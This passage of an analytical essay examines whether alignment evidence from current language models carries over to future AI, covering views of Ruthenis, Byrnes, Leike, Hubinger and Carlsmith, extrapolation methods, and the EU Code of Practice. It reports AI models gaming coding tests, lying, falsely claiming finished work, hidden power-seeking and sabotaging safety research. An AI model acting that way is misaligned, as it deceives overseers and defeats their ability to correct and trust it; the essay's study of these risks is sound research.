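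On this view, language models are both safe and limited because they lack the hidden planning needed to take over the world or found new sciences. Developers want to remove this limit. Ruthenis fears that someone will do so through what seems a small change to the architecture, still think of the result as a language model, and keep relying on a safety conclusion that no longer applies.

A critical review posted below the essay agrees that the word "AI" covers very different systems but calls the thesis overstated. According to the review, the essay leaves unclear what counts as a language model and which kinds of later training are allowed. The review also argues that a system that predicts text written by people with goals might develop goals of its own. It considers "nearly no data" too strong because fairly simple algorithms now do well at so many tasks that they probably capture some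 of what makes human brains capable.

The first of these objections has become more important since 2023. Ruthenis thought that developers could safely make language models 1,000 times larger as long as they kept the training methods of the time. Developers have since changed those methods. T1's developers, for example, trained it on tasks with hundreds of rounds of tool use, and it isn't obvious whether Ruthenis's claim covers such a model.

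Humans are also an awkward reference class because people use them to support opposite forecasts. Ruthenis cites colonisation and the persecution of heretics as evidence that agents with slightly different values often try to destroy each other. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), a dialogue about artificial superintelligence (ASI) by the AGI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, an imaginary optimist cites humans as evidence that minds usually aren't ruthless. Humans also share one evolutionary history, so eight billion people provide far fewer than eight billion independent cases.

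### The source of an AI's motives

Byrnes himself chooses a class by asking how an AI finds actions that work. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, this is an inference from dependence instead of from a sample. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI can accomplish difficult things either by imitating people or by choosing actions for their predicted results, which Byrnes calls *consequentialism*.
2. Imitation passes on people's decency along with their skills.
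3. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, so superintelligence will require consequentialism.
4. Consequentialist AI is ruthless unless its designers prevent it, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

Byrnes concludes that superintelligence will be ruthless by default, whether developers build it by modifying language models or by inventing a different kind of AI. He expects a different kind, which he calls "brain-like" AI. It would learn a model of the world, plan with it, and get its motives from reward signals. He thinks that, for safety purposes, it would have more in common with MuZero, a program that learned to play games by reinforcement learning, than with a language model.

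Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) explains that pretraining turns observed behaviour directly into the model's own behaviour. A model that sees an "a" in the text becomes more likely to write "a" in the same context. The essay contrasts this with a person without social instincts who watches someone queue for ice cream and learns how to get ice cream, but doesn't start wanting to stand in queues. Brain-like AI could likewise learn exactly what people value without coming to value it.

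Its designers would have to write the reward signals in code, and reinforcement learning programs have often exploited loopholes in such signals. For example, one program paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.

Byrnes grants that the generally nice behaviour of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is some evidence about current language models, because he thinks they get about 99 percent of their competence from imitation. In his partly invented example, a model's chance of writing a difficult proof rises from 10⁻⁵⁰ before training to 0.1 percent after pretraining and 30 percent after reinforcement learning. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pretraining contributes log₂(10⁴⁷) ≈ 156 bits and reinforcement learning contributes log₂(300) ≈ 8 bits, about 5 percent of the total.

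Eight bits are still enough to raise the probability of a behaviour from 1 in 500 to about one half. So later training could greatly change how a model behaves even if nearly all its competence came from human text. Byrnes thinks that rewarding models for completing tasks, however they do it, favours lying and cheating, and that people should worry more about language models as this kind of training grows.

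Commenters on Byrnes's dialogue questioned whether imitation and consequentialism are the only options. People also learn from surprising observations, for instance, which doesn't fit neatly into either category. Another objection is that people usually pursue goals without being ruthless, so a language model might learn to pursue goals with similar restraint by imitating them.

Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which developers seal millions of AI systems in a virtual world for thousands of years, hoping to find new sciences when they open it. The systems would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes argues that it would have to depend on what succeeds. As the systems trained on more of their own discoveries, the influence of the original human text would fade.

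One commenter replied that developers could keep training the systems in good character throughout. If such training always made up 5 percent of the material, running the process longer would not dilute it. Nobody knows whether that would be enough. Byrnes's argument therefore seems strongest for AI that never learns by imitation, and weaker for systems that start as language models and are still trained in how to behave as they develop.

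### Building each system from the last

On the *continuity view*, there may never be a large jump from one class of AI to another. Developers will build more capable systems by improving language models in small steps, and methods that work at one step will usually work at the next with some adjustment. If both are true, success in training and supervising current models is direct evidence about future ones.

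Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, makes a hopeful case of this kind in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). In early 2025, several models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited flaws in coding tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied often. Leike wrote a worried internal memo. He now thinks the memo was wrong, because Anthropic's next models improved even as the company kept increasing reinforcement learning.

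His main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke misbehaviour by putting the model under test in situations such as an imminent shutdown, and another judges the result. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was better aligned than Sonnet 4.5 from September, which was much better than Anthropic's models from May. Simple additions to the training data also reduced one type of misbehaviour by AI agents to almost zero.

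Leike calls the audits very imperfect, and Anthropic was assessing its own models. He also says it would be fairly easy to make an equally capable but malicious Claude. Good behaviour therefore depends on what developers choose to train, as well as on what language models are like. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, similarly thinks the level of risk depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it.

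Leike doesn't project these results all the way to superintelligence. People can still read and understand what current models produce, and he considers the problem unsolved for models whose actions people can't follow. His immediate target is AI that does alignment research about as well as people do, which he expects to develop gradually from existing models. One commenter worried that many copies of one model would make the same mistakes, whereas independent research groups can catch each other's errors.

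Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, agrees in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models are pretty well aligned. But he thinks developers have mainly met the easy versions of the problem. The misaligned models found so far were easy to detect, partly because they wrote their bad reasoning down. He discusses three ways in which training could produce a misaligned model:

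| Source of misalignment | Chance of catastrophe, as he put it in early 2024 | His view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 5–10% | 1–5%, as larger models have remained predictors |
| Reinforcement learning that selects a bad character learned in pretraining | 10–15% | Only easily detected cases so far |
| Extensive reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Most worrying, and developers have barely met it |

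Hubinger lowers the first estimate in light of the good results from pretrained models, but doesn't treat them as evidence against the third danger. This is more careful than putting every finding about AI into one reference class. Later models have moved somewhat closer to the conditions he worries about. T1 was trained on very long tasks, and GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's, although neither fact shows that a model has hidden goals.

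A commenter named Adrià replied that each aligned model can help train and monitor a slightly more capable one, so nobody has to make a long projection. As evidence, he cited an experiment in which people with AI assistance supervised a stronger model. Others answered that the people and the AI in that experiment had complementary skills, so the result might not hold for AI that is better at everything.

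Hubinger also expects the gap between successive models to grow, because he thinks AI progress is exponential. A commenter who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, objected that whether progress is exponential depends on the units. The length of tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, but its logarithm and the index have both grown linearly.

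Even if each step is equally risky, the total risk can be large. If each new model has a 99 percent chance of remaining aligned, the chance that twenty in a row do is 82 percent. At 95 percent per step, it is 36 percent. Adrià expects people to notice failures and correct them. Hubinger worries that a misaligned model would sabotage safety research and pass its own goals to its successor, which could make one failure permanent.

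Adrià and Hubinger also disagree about how strongly reinforcement learning will favour power-seeking. Adrià expects the pressure to be weak compared with everything that keeps models harmless, while Hubinger thinks that tasks such as running a business for profit would directly reward gathering resources and influence. The disagreement matters because the effect compounds over training. In an invented example, the odds are initially 20 to 1 that a model has a harmless character. If each of ten rounds of training multiplies the odds of a harmful character by 1.02, the chance that the model ends up harmful is about 6 percent. If each round multiplies them by 1.5, the chance is 74 percent.

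Some of the disagreement arises because people are projecting different properties. Hubinger said he would probably prefer the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach after extended reflection to those of a median human. Another commenter thought the model had covered no more than a millionth of the distance to human-level values in this sense. Good behaviour in an audit doesn't settle their disagreement, because it doesn't show what the model would choose if it had far more knowledge and power.

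### Human concepts without human motives

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, takes a position between these. Pretraining on human text probably gives a model concepts such as goodness, which later training can turn into motives. Natural selection could not turn genetic fitness into a motive in this way, because early humans had no concept of it. Carlsmith thinks this is a real difference between evolution and AI training, but he doesn't assume that the resulting motives will be good.

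Emergent misalignment is a possible example. On Carlsmith's reading, a model trained to write bad code seems to infer what sort of character would write it, then behaves elsewhere like that character, which is recognisably human and also bad.

Carlsmith finds it plausible that an AI's motives will be strange in some ways, but he doesn't think it follows that they will be catastrophic. An image classifier can mistake a slightly altered photo of a gorilla for a school bus, which no person would do, yet it handles most new photos well. The important question is whether an AI's strangeness would appear in situations where it could do enormous harm, and whether it would then lead the AI to seize power. He hopes people can build AI that follows instructions safely and helps them prepare for the next generation of AI, without first needing to build one they could trust with unlimited power.

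Carlsmith considers it safer to give a well-tested model new opportunities if it doesn't also become much more capable at the same time. He also accepts that safety methods that worked on one design might fail if developers switched to a fundamentally new one. His middle position therefore offers much less reassurance about Byrnes's brain-like AI than about better language models.

### Can any result count against these views?

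Critics often complain that the reference class used by sceptics such as Ruthenis and Byrnes protects their view from counterevidence. The sceptics can call a language model's good behaviour irrelevant because the model isn't the dangerous kind of AI, but still count bad behaviour as an early sign of danger. Carlsmith similarly criticises people who become more worried when alignment fails but not less worried when it succeeds.

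Probability theory rules out this combination. Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance to the claim that future AI will be ruthless, and a 30 percent chance to the next audit finding serious scheming. If such a finding would raise the first figure to 80 percent, a clean audit has to lower it to

(50 − 0.3 × 80) / 0.7 ≈ 37 percent.

The sceptic can avoid lowering the estimate by treating both results as irrelevant, but then can't cite failures of present models as warnings either.

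Ruthenis avoids this mistake in the 2023 essay by predicting that language models trained in the same way will stay safe at any size. If one of them developed secret long-term plans, that would count against the essay's account. The essay's claim about AGI is harder to test, because doing so would require AGI or something close to it.

Some sceptical predictions have already done badly. Adrià points out that, according to older arguments, AI would pass through the human range of ability very quickly and would look like a ruthless optimiser even at a human level. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), the podcast host Liron said that using coding agents had slightly changed his view. He had expected that even an AI asked for a cup of coffee would try to optimise the whole universe, but the agents did their work and then stopped. Byrnes, his guest, was not reassured,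 because he expects the dangerous AI to belong to a different paradigm. But he admitted that, if forced to guess in advance, he would have underestimated how powerful language models would become.

A similar complaint about the continuity view is that any result can support it. Its supporters can treat good results as evidence that the methods work and bad results as lessons for the next model. Adrià's original comment comes close to this, since it treats the episode in which xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler" as something developers can learn from. Leike's record is better, because bad results worried him enough to write a memo and good ones later changed his mind.

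A long list of good results can still be weak evidence. If Leike and Hubinger both expect a model to refuse harmful requests in chat, we can't decide between their views by seeing it refuse, just as we couldn't decide between "green" and "grue" by finding more green emeralds.

Adrià named several findings that would count against his view, and Carlsmith described one that would change his own. The other entries in this table follow from the arguments.

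| View | Observation that should weaken it |
|---|---|
| Ruthenis | A system independently founds a new science, and thorough inspection finds no hidden planning |
| Byrnes | An AI learns far beyond human knowledge with no human input and remains considerate |
| Hubinger | Small models trained hard on long real-world tasks repeatedly fail to develop hidden power-seeking |
| Leike | Models start to get worse on audits despite the usual corrections, as reinforcement learning increases |
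| Adrià | A model that seems aligned falsifies safety research without leaving any sign in its reasoning |
| Carlsmith | Models conclude that their aims differ from people's and that they should therefore take power |

The test for Byrnes's view is the least practical because it requires building roughly the system he warns about. Researchers could run a weaker test by trying to write a reward function that makes small reinforcement learning agents considerate in situations they never trained on. Success would answer part of his fourth premise, but researchers would still have to project the result to much more capable agents.

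### The "outside view"

People in disputes like this often appeal to the *outside view*, which originally meant forecasting from the record of similar cases rather than the details of the case at hand. In his 2021 essay "Taboo 'Outside View'", the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people were using the term for many other things, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting claims that sound strange. Evidence that reference classes improve forecasts doesn't automatically support these other practices. He recommended dropping the term and naming the specific method instead.

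Following that advice separates three arguments that can sound alike. "Each new language model has turned out fine" extrapolates a trend. "More intelligent species tend to displace less intelligent ones" relies on a reference class, and Freitas-Groff's estimates for that class varied enormously with the choice of species. The imaginary optimist's complaint that a ruthless superintelligence is a "very specific and strange thing to expect" doesn't rely on a trend or a reference class.

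Ruthenis puts the burden of proof on people who think language models can become AGI, while Byrnes's optimist puts it on Byrnes. Calling either view the default doesn't settle which is right. It is more informative for each of them to give probabilities for the steps in the projection, which are that developers build the new AI from language models and that whatever makes language models behave well survives the further training.

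Suppose one forecaster gives 80 percent to the first step and 75 percent to the second if the first is true, for a joint probability of 60 percent. Another gives 20 percent to each, for a joint probability of 4 percent. Both give the new AI a 95 percent chance of behaving well if both steps happen and a 10 percent chance otherwise, so their forecasts of good behavior are 61 and 13 percent. As in the earlier calculation with *q*, more good results from language models would change either forecast only slightly unless they also changed the forecaster's probabilities for the two steps. Byrnes doubts both steps, while Hubinger's main concern is the second, so experiments on what survives long reinforcement learning could change Hubinger's forecast more than Byrnes's.

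## Can a reference class be chosen without assuming the answer?

A forecaster who says a model's good behaviour has a 75 percent chance of surviving further training needs some basis for that number. The best evidence would come from testing the new model, but anyone who could do that thoroughly wouldn't need a forecast. Without such tests, it is hard to see how the forecaster could know that the older models in the reference class resemble the new one in the ways that matter.

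### The extrapolator's circle

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they use animals to learn about people. In *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, LaFollette and Shanks (1995) asked what would justify using evidence that a chemical harms rats to conclude that it harms people. Rats and people must share the relevant causes, and their other differences must not affect the result. Researchers can be confident of this only if they understand the condition in detail in both species, and by then they probably know most of what they were using the rats to find out.

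The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the *extrapolator's circle* in his book *Across the Boundaries*. He also described a simple way of ignoring it, which is to assume that the source and target are alike unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Trott's review *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* points out that this assumption makes extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least. Under it, an outsider who knew nothing about a company's training recipe would be more justified in projecting old results than the engineer who wrote it.

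LaFollette and Shanks reject two other shortcuts. The first is inferring shared causes from a shared function, a mistake that Millikan's swimming animals also illustrate. People, rats and pigs can all dispose of the chemical phenol, but the reaction that processes about 80 percent of it in people processes 45 percent in rats and is largely absent in pigs. The second is relying on common ancestry. Rats and mice are close relatives, yet only 70 percent of substances tested for causing cancer gave the same result in both. A shared developer is therefore not enough to show that two models will respond alike to new training.

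They still think animals are a good source of hypotheses about people, though researchers then have to test those hypotheses in other ways. Small models could similarly give alignment researchers hypotheses to test, even when the models are a poor basis for a forecast.

### Comparing only the stages that matter

Steel's own way out of the circle is *comparative process tracing*:

1. Work out the chain of steps from cause to result in the source.
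2. Identify the steps where the target is likely to differ in a way that would change the result.
3. Compare the source and target at those steps, or at a later step that would reveal any important difference earlier in the chain.

His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that caused liver cancer in rats but not in mice when tested. Researchers couldn't ethically give it to people to see whether people respond like rats or like mice. They found that all three species begin to process aflatoxin similarly, but mice then detoxify it very effectively, while rats and people do not. In rats, the remaining compound binds to DNA and causes a characteristic mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded, without following the whole process in a living person, that the rat was the better guide to the effect on people.

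The same method could be applied to whether a chat model will still refuse harmful requests after long reinforcement learning on tasks.

| Stage | Could the new training change it? | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the request | Unlikely | None needed |
| It recognises the harm | Possibly, if the harm becomes clear only after many steps | How often it labels harmful requests correctly |
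| Recognising the harm leads it to decline | Quite likely, because the training rewards finishing tasks | How often it declines requests that it labels harmful |
| It keeps declining as work continues | Quite likely, because the old model did only short tasks | Its answers early and late in a long task |

Suppose the chat model recognises 98 percent of harmful requests and declines 97 percent of those, or about 95 percent overall. A tenth of the way through the new training, the developer tests a checkpoint. It still recognises 98 percent but declines only 80 percent of those, or about 78 percent overall. Long before training ends, the developer has good reason not to project the 95 percent figure.

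If neither number had changed, the result would be less informative, since the other nine-tenths of the training could still change them. The same asymmetry appears in other fields. Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021) conclude in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation* that evidence about mechanisms can be reliable as a reason against extrapolating but is highly questionable as a reason for it.

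The developer could also be wrong about the chain of stages. During long tasks, a model might learn to split a harmful job into parts that each look harmless. It would then never reach the stage of recognising the harm, and a test that presents each request whole would not reveal this.

*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) raises the broader difficulty that forecasters usually want to predict the effect of something nobody has tried on the target. The aflatoxin researchers were instead trying to explain liver cancer in people who had already eaten aflatoxin. Khosrowi gives the example of handing out bed nets to prevent malaria, which some people use for fishing. Records from a village that has never had nets can't show what its residents would do with them.

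Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process, for example by trying the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking residents how they would use the nets. Alignment researchers could similarly try the new reward on a small model and ask the engineers which shortcuts it might encourage. The answers might be wrong, but researchers can get them before the target model exists.

### Adjusting for a different mix of cases

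Sometimes the source and target differ only in how common each type of case is. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a theory of *transportability*, which sets out when researchers can transfer a causal finding from one population to another. In one example, researchers want to apply the results of a Los Angeles trial to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well at any given age in both cities, they can take the effect at each age from Los Angeles and weight it by the share of New Yorkers who are that age.

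For a failure rate, the simplest version of their formula is

*P*\*(failure) = Σ *P*(failure given *z*) × *P*\*(*z*),

where *z* is the type of case and the asterisk marks the target. In words, the target rate is the sum, over the types of case, of the source's failure rate for each type multiplied by that type's share in the target.

Suppose a model fails on 2 percent of short tasks and 20 percent of long ones. If 90 percent of its tasks are short, its overall failure rate is

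0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 percent.

Users are expected to give its successor mostly long tasks, with only 30 percent short. The formula then predicts

0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 20 = 14.6 percent.

Applying the 3.8 percent to the successor would underestimate its failures almost fourfold, even if the successor was just as reliable as the old model on each type of task.

But the successor's training recipe may change the 2 and 20 percent failure rates. If its rates are 1 and 8 percent, it will fail on 5.9 percent of tasks. If they are 5 and 50 percent, it will fail on 36.5 percent. The formula gives 14.6 percent in both cases because it uses the old model's rates, and knowing the exact mix of tasks can't correct that error.

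Pearl and Bareinboim make this assumption explicit with a *selection diagram*. Researchers draw an arrow from each cause to its effect, then add a marker wherever the source and target might differ in what determines a variable. If the only marker is on task length, the formula works. A marker on failure means the new recipe might change the failure rate at each length, so researchers can't reuse the old model's rates. If every variable has a marker, they have no reason to think anything carries over. Researchers who leave a marker out are claiming that the variable is determined the same way in the source and target, and they need to support that claim.

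The formula can also fail when the model hasn't changed, if researchers sort cases by the wrong feature. Suppose they record the length of the user's prompt because they can't observe the length of the task. In the old tests, half of the long prompts led to long tasks, and the model failed on 11 percent of the long prompts. If 90 percent of the new users' long prompts lead to long tasks, the model fails on 18.2 percent of them. The old rate would carry over if long prompts were a homogeneous class in Salmon's sense, or at least led to the same mix of tasks in the old tests and among the new users.

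Pearl and Bareinboim show that the same recorded data can fit situations that require different formulas. Choosing the right formula takes knowledge of the mechanisms, which they admit is a demanding requirement.

Khosrowi thinks this kind of adjustment is still circular. Reweighting corrects for differences between two populations in how common a factor is, but not in whether or how strongly that factor affects the result. To confirm that long tasks still raise the failure rate by 18 points, researchers would have to test the successor on both short and long tasks. They could then use the successor's own failure rates and would not need the old model's.

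This is a strong objection to requiring full confirmation, but researchers could still run a smaller check by testing the successor on short tasks alone. A rate of 5 percent would show that the old rates no longer apply, while a rate of 2 percent would be some evidence, though far from proof, that the rate for long tasks hasn't changed either.

### Auditing a claim about a successor

Many claims about new models combine several studies, often by different people. In work published in July 2026, Reynolds proposes a *projectibility audit* that examines each step of such an argument separately. The auditor describes the step's source and target in five fields and checks whether they match.

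In a hypothetical example, model M falsely claims to have finished a task 12 percent of the time. A training method reduces this rate to 2 percent, and the developer claims that the same method will keep it below 3 percent in M's successor.

| Field | What the developer tested | What the claim covers | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | M, a chat model | A successor with long reinforcement learning | No |
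| Population | Coding tasks written from 50 templates | Coding tasks that users submit | No |
| Conditions | Up to 20 rounds of tool use | Up to 300 rounds | No |
| Outcome | False claims of finished work, checked by a program | The same | Yes |
| Period | One version, in March | All versions over the next six months | No |

For each mismatch, the developer needs either separate evidence that the difference doesn't matter or a narrower claim. Some of that evidence doesn't depend on the successor. For example, the developer could test M on users' tasks with 300 rounds of tool use, which would leave only the object and the period unmatched.

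For support to pass from one study to the next, Reynolds requires two things besides matching fields. The studies' assumptions must be compatible, including assumptions about anything that changes the size of an effect. The combined result must also include the uncertainty in both studies and account for any data, graders or model ancestry they share.

Suppose the successor makes false claims in 5 percent of tasks, and a second study of the same models and tasks finds that a monitor catches 90 percent of false claims. Together, these figures suggest that 0.5 percent of tasks end with an uncaught false claim. But the successor's training method may have removed the obvious false claims and left the subtle ones. If the monitor catches only 40 percent of the successor's false claims, 3 percent of tasks end with an uncaught one, six times as many. Both studies could still be accurate, because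 the 90 percent is an average over several models. If they used the same faulty grader, though, both could be wrong in the same direction.

The audit gives each step a verdict of *supported*, *defeated* or *unresolved*, under a rule fixed before anyone sees the results. Reynolds illustrates this with made-up figures for an AI legal assistant. The law firm will accept serious defects in up to 3 percent of memos and wants 95 percent confidence. Leaving aside a separate rule about citations that lead nowhere, the verdicts for three samples of 200 memos are as follows.

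| Defective memos | Relevant 95% bound on the true rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |

Two defects in 200 is only 1 percent, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 3 percent.

By this standard, the developer's claim about the successor is unresolved until someone tests the successor. The same is true of Reynolds's own example, a later version of the legal assistant. Anyone who has to decide before then still needs a probability. The audit doesn't provide one, but it does show which evidence is missing and who could collect it. Nobody has yet tested whether such audits lead to better decisions, and Reynolds calls for a study of this.

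Suppose the developer then tests the successor and finds one false claim in 200 tasks. This result supports the claim about the successor but doesn't show that M was a good guide to it. Reynolds calls this *replacement*, because the direct evidence takes the place of the projection. To learn whether such findings usually carry over, researchers need to check projections across many models.

### Holding out whole families

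Researchers can check a reference class by setting aside some measured models, forecasting their results from the others, and comparing the forecasts with the measurements. Reynolds's rule is that what they set aside should match the scope of the claim. For a claim about new model families, they need to set aside whole families, because a single model's results are too easy to forecast from others in its family.

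Suppose four families of five models have average failure rates of 5, 10, 30 and 35 percent, and every model is within two points of its family's average. If researchers set aside one model and forecast its rate from the average of its four siblings, the error is at most 2.5 points. If they set aside a whole family and forecast from the average of the other three, the errors are much larger.

| Family set aside | Forecast from the other three | Error |
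|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 20 points |
| 10% | 23.3% | 13.3 |
| 30% | 16.7% | 13.3 |
| 35% | 15% | 20 |

The average error is about 17 points. Partial pooling wouldn't help, because a new family has no result of its own to combine with the average.

Now suppose the first two families had only preference training and the last two had long reinforcement learning. Forecasting each family from the other family with the same type of training reduces the error to 5 points, which suggests that grouping models by type of training gives a better reference class than grouping all language models together.

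This is persuasive only if the researchers named the class before they saw the results. There are three ways to divide four families into two pairs, so a random division would do equally well one time in three. The risk of a lucky fit grows quickly as researchers try more classes. If they try ten irrelevant classes, each with an independent 20 percent chance of fitting by luck, the chance that at least one fits is 89 percent. They should therefore write down the class, the property, the forecast and the error they will accept, and leave some families unmeasured until they have done so.

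A class that passes this check may still be useless for projecting results to a new training paradigm. To test that use, the researchers would have to hold out both families with long reinforcement learning and forecast their results from the two families without it. The forecast would be 7.5 percent and the true average 32.5 percent, an error of 25 points.

Even a perfect forecasting record is weak evidence when it covers few families. If forecasts succeed for all four held-out families, a standard 95 percent interval for the underlying success rate runs from 40 to 100 percent. Ten out of ten raises the lower end to 69 percent. The families also have to be separate, because a family that learned from another's outputs isn't held out if the other is still among the sources. Outsiders often can't tell whether this has happened, as Tang and colleagues found with Pythia.

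The record used to judge a reference class should include its failures as well as its successes. LaFollette and Shanks discuss the claim that every chemical known to cause cancer in people also causes it in rats. This is weak evidence for using rats, because in one test rats also developed cancer from 19 of 20 chemicals that probably don't cause it in people. A reference class can also make the opposite error and still look accurate. If 95 of 100 models are safe, a class that always predicts safety will be right 95 percent of the time but miss all five dangerous models.

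### Does background theory assume the answer?

All these methods depend on prior knowledge. Steel's researchers must know where a difference is likely, Pearl and Bareinboim's must know where to put the markers, and Reynolds's auditors must think of the differences that could defeat a claim. Holding out families also requires deciding what counts as a family and which features might matter. Reynolds concedes that observations alone never determine which differences to investigate. A sceptic could conclude that these methods still choose a reference class, but do so through background theory, which makes the choice harder to see.

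Choosing a reference class always requires assumptions, but some leave more to find out than others. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, gives two requirements that help distinguish them. Researchers must be able to support the assumptions with evidence they can realistically get, and evidence from the system already studied must still contribute to the conclusion. The assumption that the new model will refuse harmful requests fails the second requirement, because anyone who knew that would not need the old results. The assumption that long reinforcement learning doesn't reduce how often a model refuses requests it recognises as harmful meets that requirement, because a forecaster still needs the old model's refusal rate to predict the new one's.

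The second statement is also general enough to test with the kind of checkpoint experiment suggested earlier for Jackson's condition. If long reinforcement learning sharply reduced the rate in four of six families, researchers should give up the assumption and any reference class that relied on it. If the assumption were unstated, the forecaster could dismiss each failure as a special case. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because a stated assumption attracts criticism. That criticism is useful in alignment research, since a competitor or regulator may know of a model that the forecaster has never tested.

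This reply doesn't remove the circularity entirely, since applying a result from small checkpoints to a large model is another projection. But it leaves the forecaster with a smaller question, which several groups can investigate without the target model.

A theory can also pass such tests and then stop being true because of the change whose effect it is meant to predict. Steel describes an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year. At first, most villagers were better off. But landowners now had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring labourers. They also no longer had a reason to give the feasts and harvest bonuses that had helped them secure workers. Someone who accurately understood the old village economy could still have wrongly predicted that labourers would do well.

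Long reinforcement learning could change a model in a similar way, for example by teaching it to plan around its own refusals. A forecaster can prepare for this by stating when the theory applies, perhaps only while training includes harmful requests and penalises the model for carrying them out. If the developer drops those requests from training, the forecaster knows to stop using the old refusal rates before the new model fails.

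## How do developers and regulators decide that two models are alike enough?

Developers update their models too often to repeat every safety test on each version. AI safety rules therefore have to specify when an earlier assessment is good enough for a new version, and each such rule contains a reference class.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has an unusually explicit standard for deciding that two models are alike enough. Independent experts drafted the Code, published in July 2025, and companies can sign it as a way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The relevant part is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers models with *systemic risk*, meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could affect the whole EU market.

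Even deciding which models the chapter covers involves a reference class. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, but developers can estimate it fairly easily.

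### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Under the Code, a developer can claim that a new model is *similarly safe or safer* than a *safe reference model*. The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out, or its developer has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office.
- The developer making the comparison knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
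- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model has to meet three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
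- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material rise in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The developer also has to allow a safety margin for uncertainty, such as measurement error.

The comparison covers one risk at a time, so a model could be similarly safe with regard to biological weapons but not cyberattacks.

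If the claim holds, the developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk, give them free access to the model after release, or publish a summary of its report on the model. It must still do its own assessment of the model and explain to the AI Office how the comparison meets the conditions. The exemptions mainly reduce outside scrutiny, which might have shown that the two models were less alike than the developer thought.

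In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos, founder of the research group SaferAI, gives the example that if Anthropic trained its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together, it could demonstrate the safety of Opus, apply similar safeguards to the other two and do very little extra work on them. That is reasonable for a risk that depends mostly on capability, such as help with building weapons, but less reasonable for alignment properties. A less capable model can have worse tendencies, as Canale found with false answers.

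### Which changes of recipe count?

The conditions on the new model don't mention its training data, objective or architecture. A change to any of these matters only if it has effects that the developer has measured, knows about or could foresee. The table applies the provision to an invented case in which the reference model is a chat model and the risk is that people lose control of the AI.

| Difference in the new model | Result under the provision |
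|---|---|
| Clearly higher benchmark scores | Fails |
| Weaker safeguards | Fails if a material rise in risk is foreseeable |
| Tools that open a new route to harm | Fails if the developer foresees that route |
| Long reinforcement learning, with equal scores and no known change in behaviour | Passes unless there are other grounds for concern |
| A new tendency that appears only after hours of work | Passes until someone finds or foresees it |

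The required benchmarks measure only capabilities. A developer could therefore meet the second condition without measuring any alignment properties, even though the Code lists misalignment and power-seeking among the sources of risk.

The third condition is close to presuming likeness by default, a shortcut that Steel described. A developer that runs fewer tests will know of fewer differences. In Reynolds's audit, by contrast, an unexamined mismatch leaves the claim unresolved.

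A strict regulator could still use the words "other reasonable grounds" to close much of this gap. Several alignment findings changed when the training recipe changed, which is arguably a reasonable ground for doubting that a model with a new training stage is like its predecessor.

Other parts of the Code cover training method more fully. A developer's report must describe the model's training method and data, explain how they differ from those of the developer's other models on the market, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the case for safety would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if further training, new tools or more computation at the time of use materially changes what the model can do or tends to do. The Code lists a less legible chain of thought, which OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra, as one example of information that the AI Office needs.

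The Code also uses a second, looser class, the "similar model." A serious incident involving a similar model can oblige a developer to reconsider its own, and the developer need only assume, from whatever information it has, that the two are materially alike. The Code therefore requires less evidence of similarity to apply a warning to another model than to apply an exemption. This is reasonable, since a needless check usually does far less harm than a missed danger.

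Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the AI Act's rules for these models. Its questions and answers on the Code, last updated on 20 July, don't explain how to judge whether two models are similar. When companies that signed the Code met the AI Office on 17 July, the safety discussion covered monitoring after release and clauses that let a company respond to a competitor's unsafe model, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Outsiders may have trouble finding out how often developers use the similarity provision, because developers that use it don't have to publish a summary.

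### When does a changed model become a new one?

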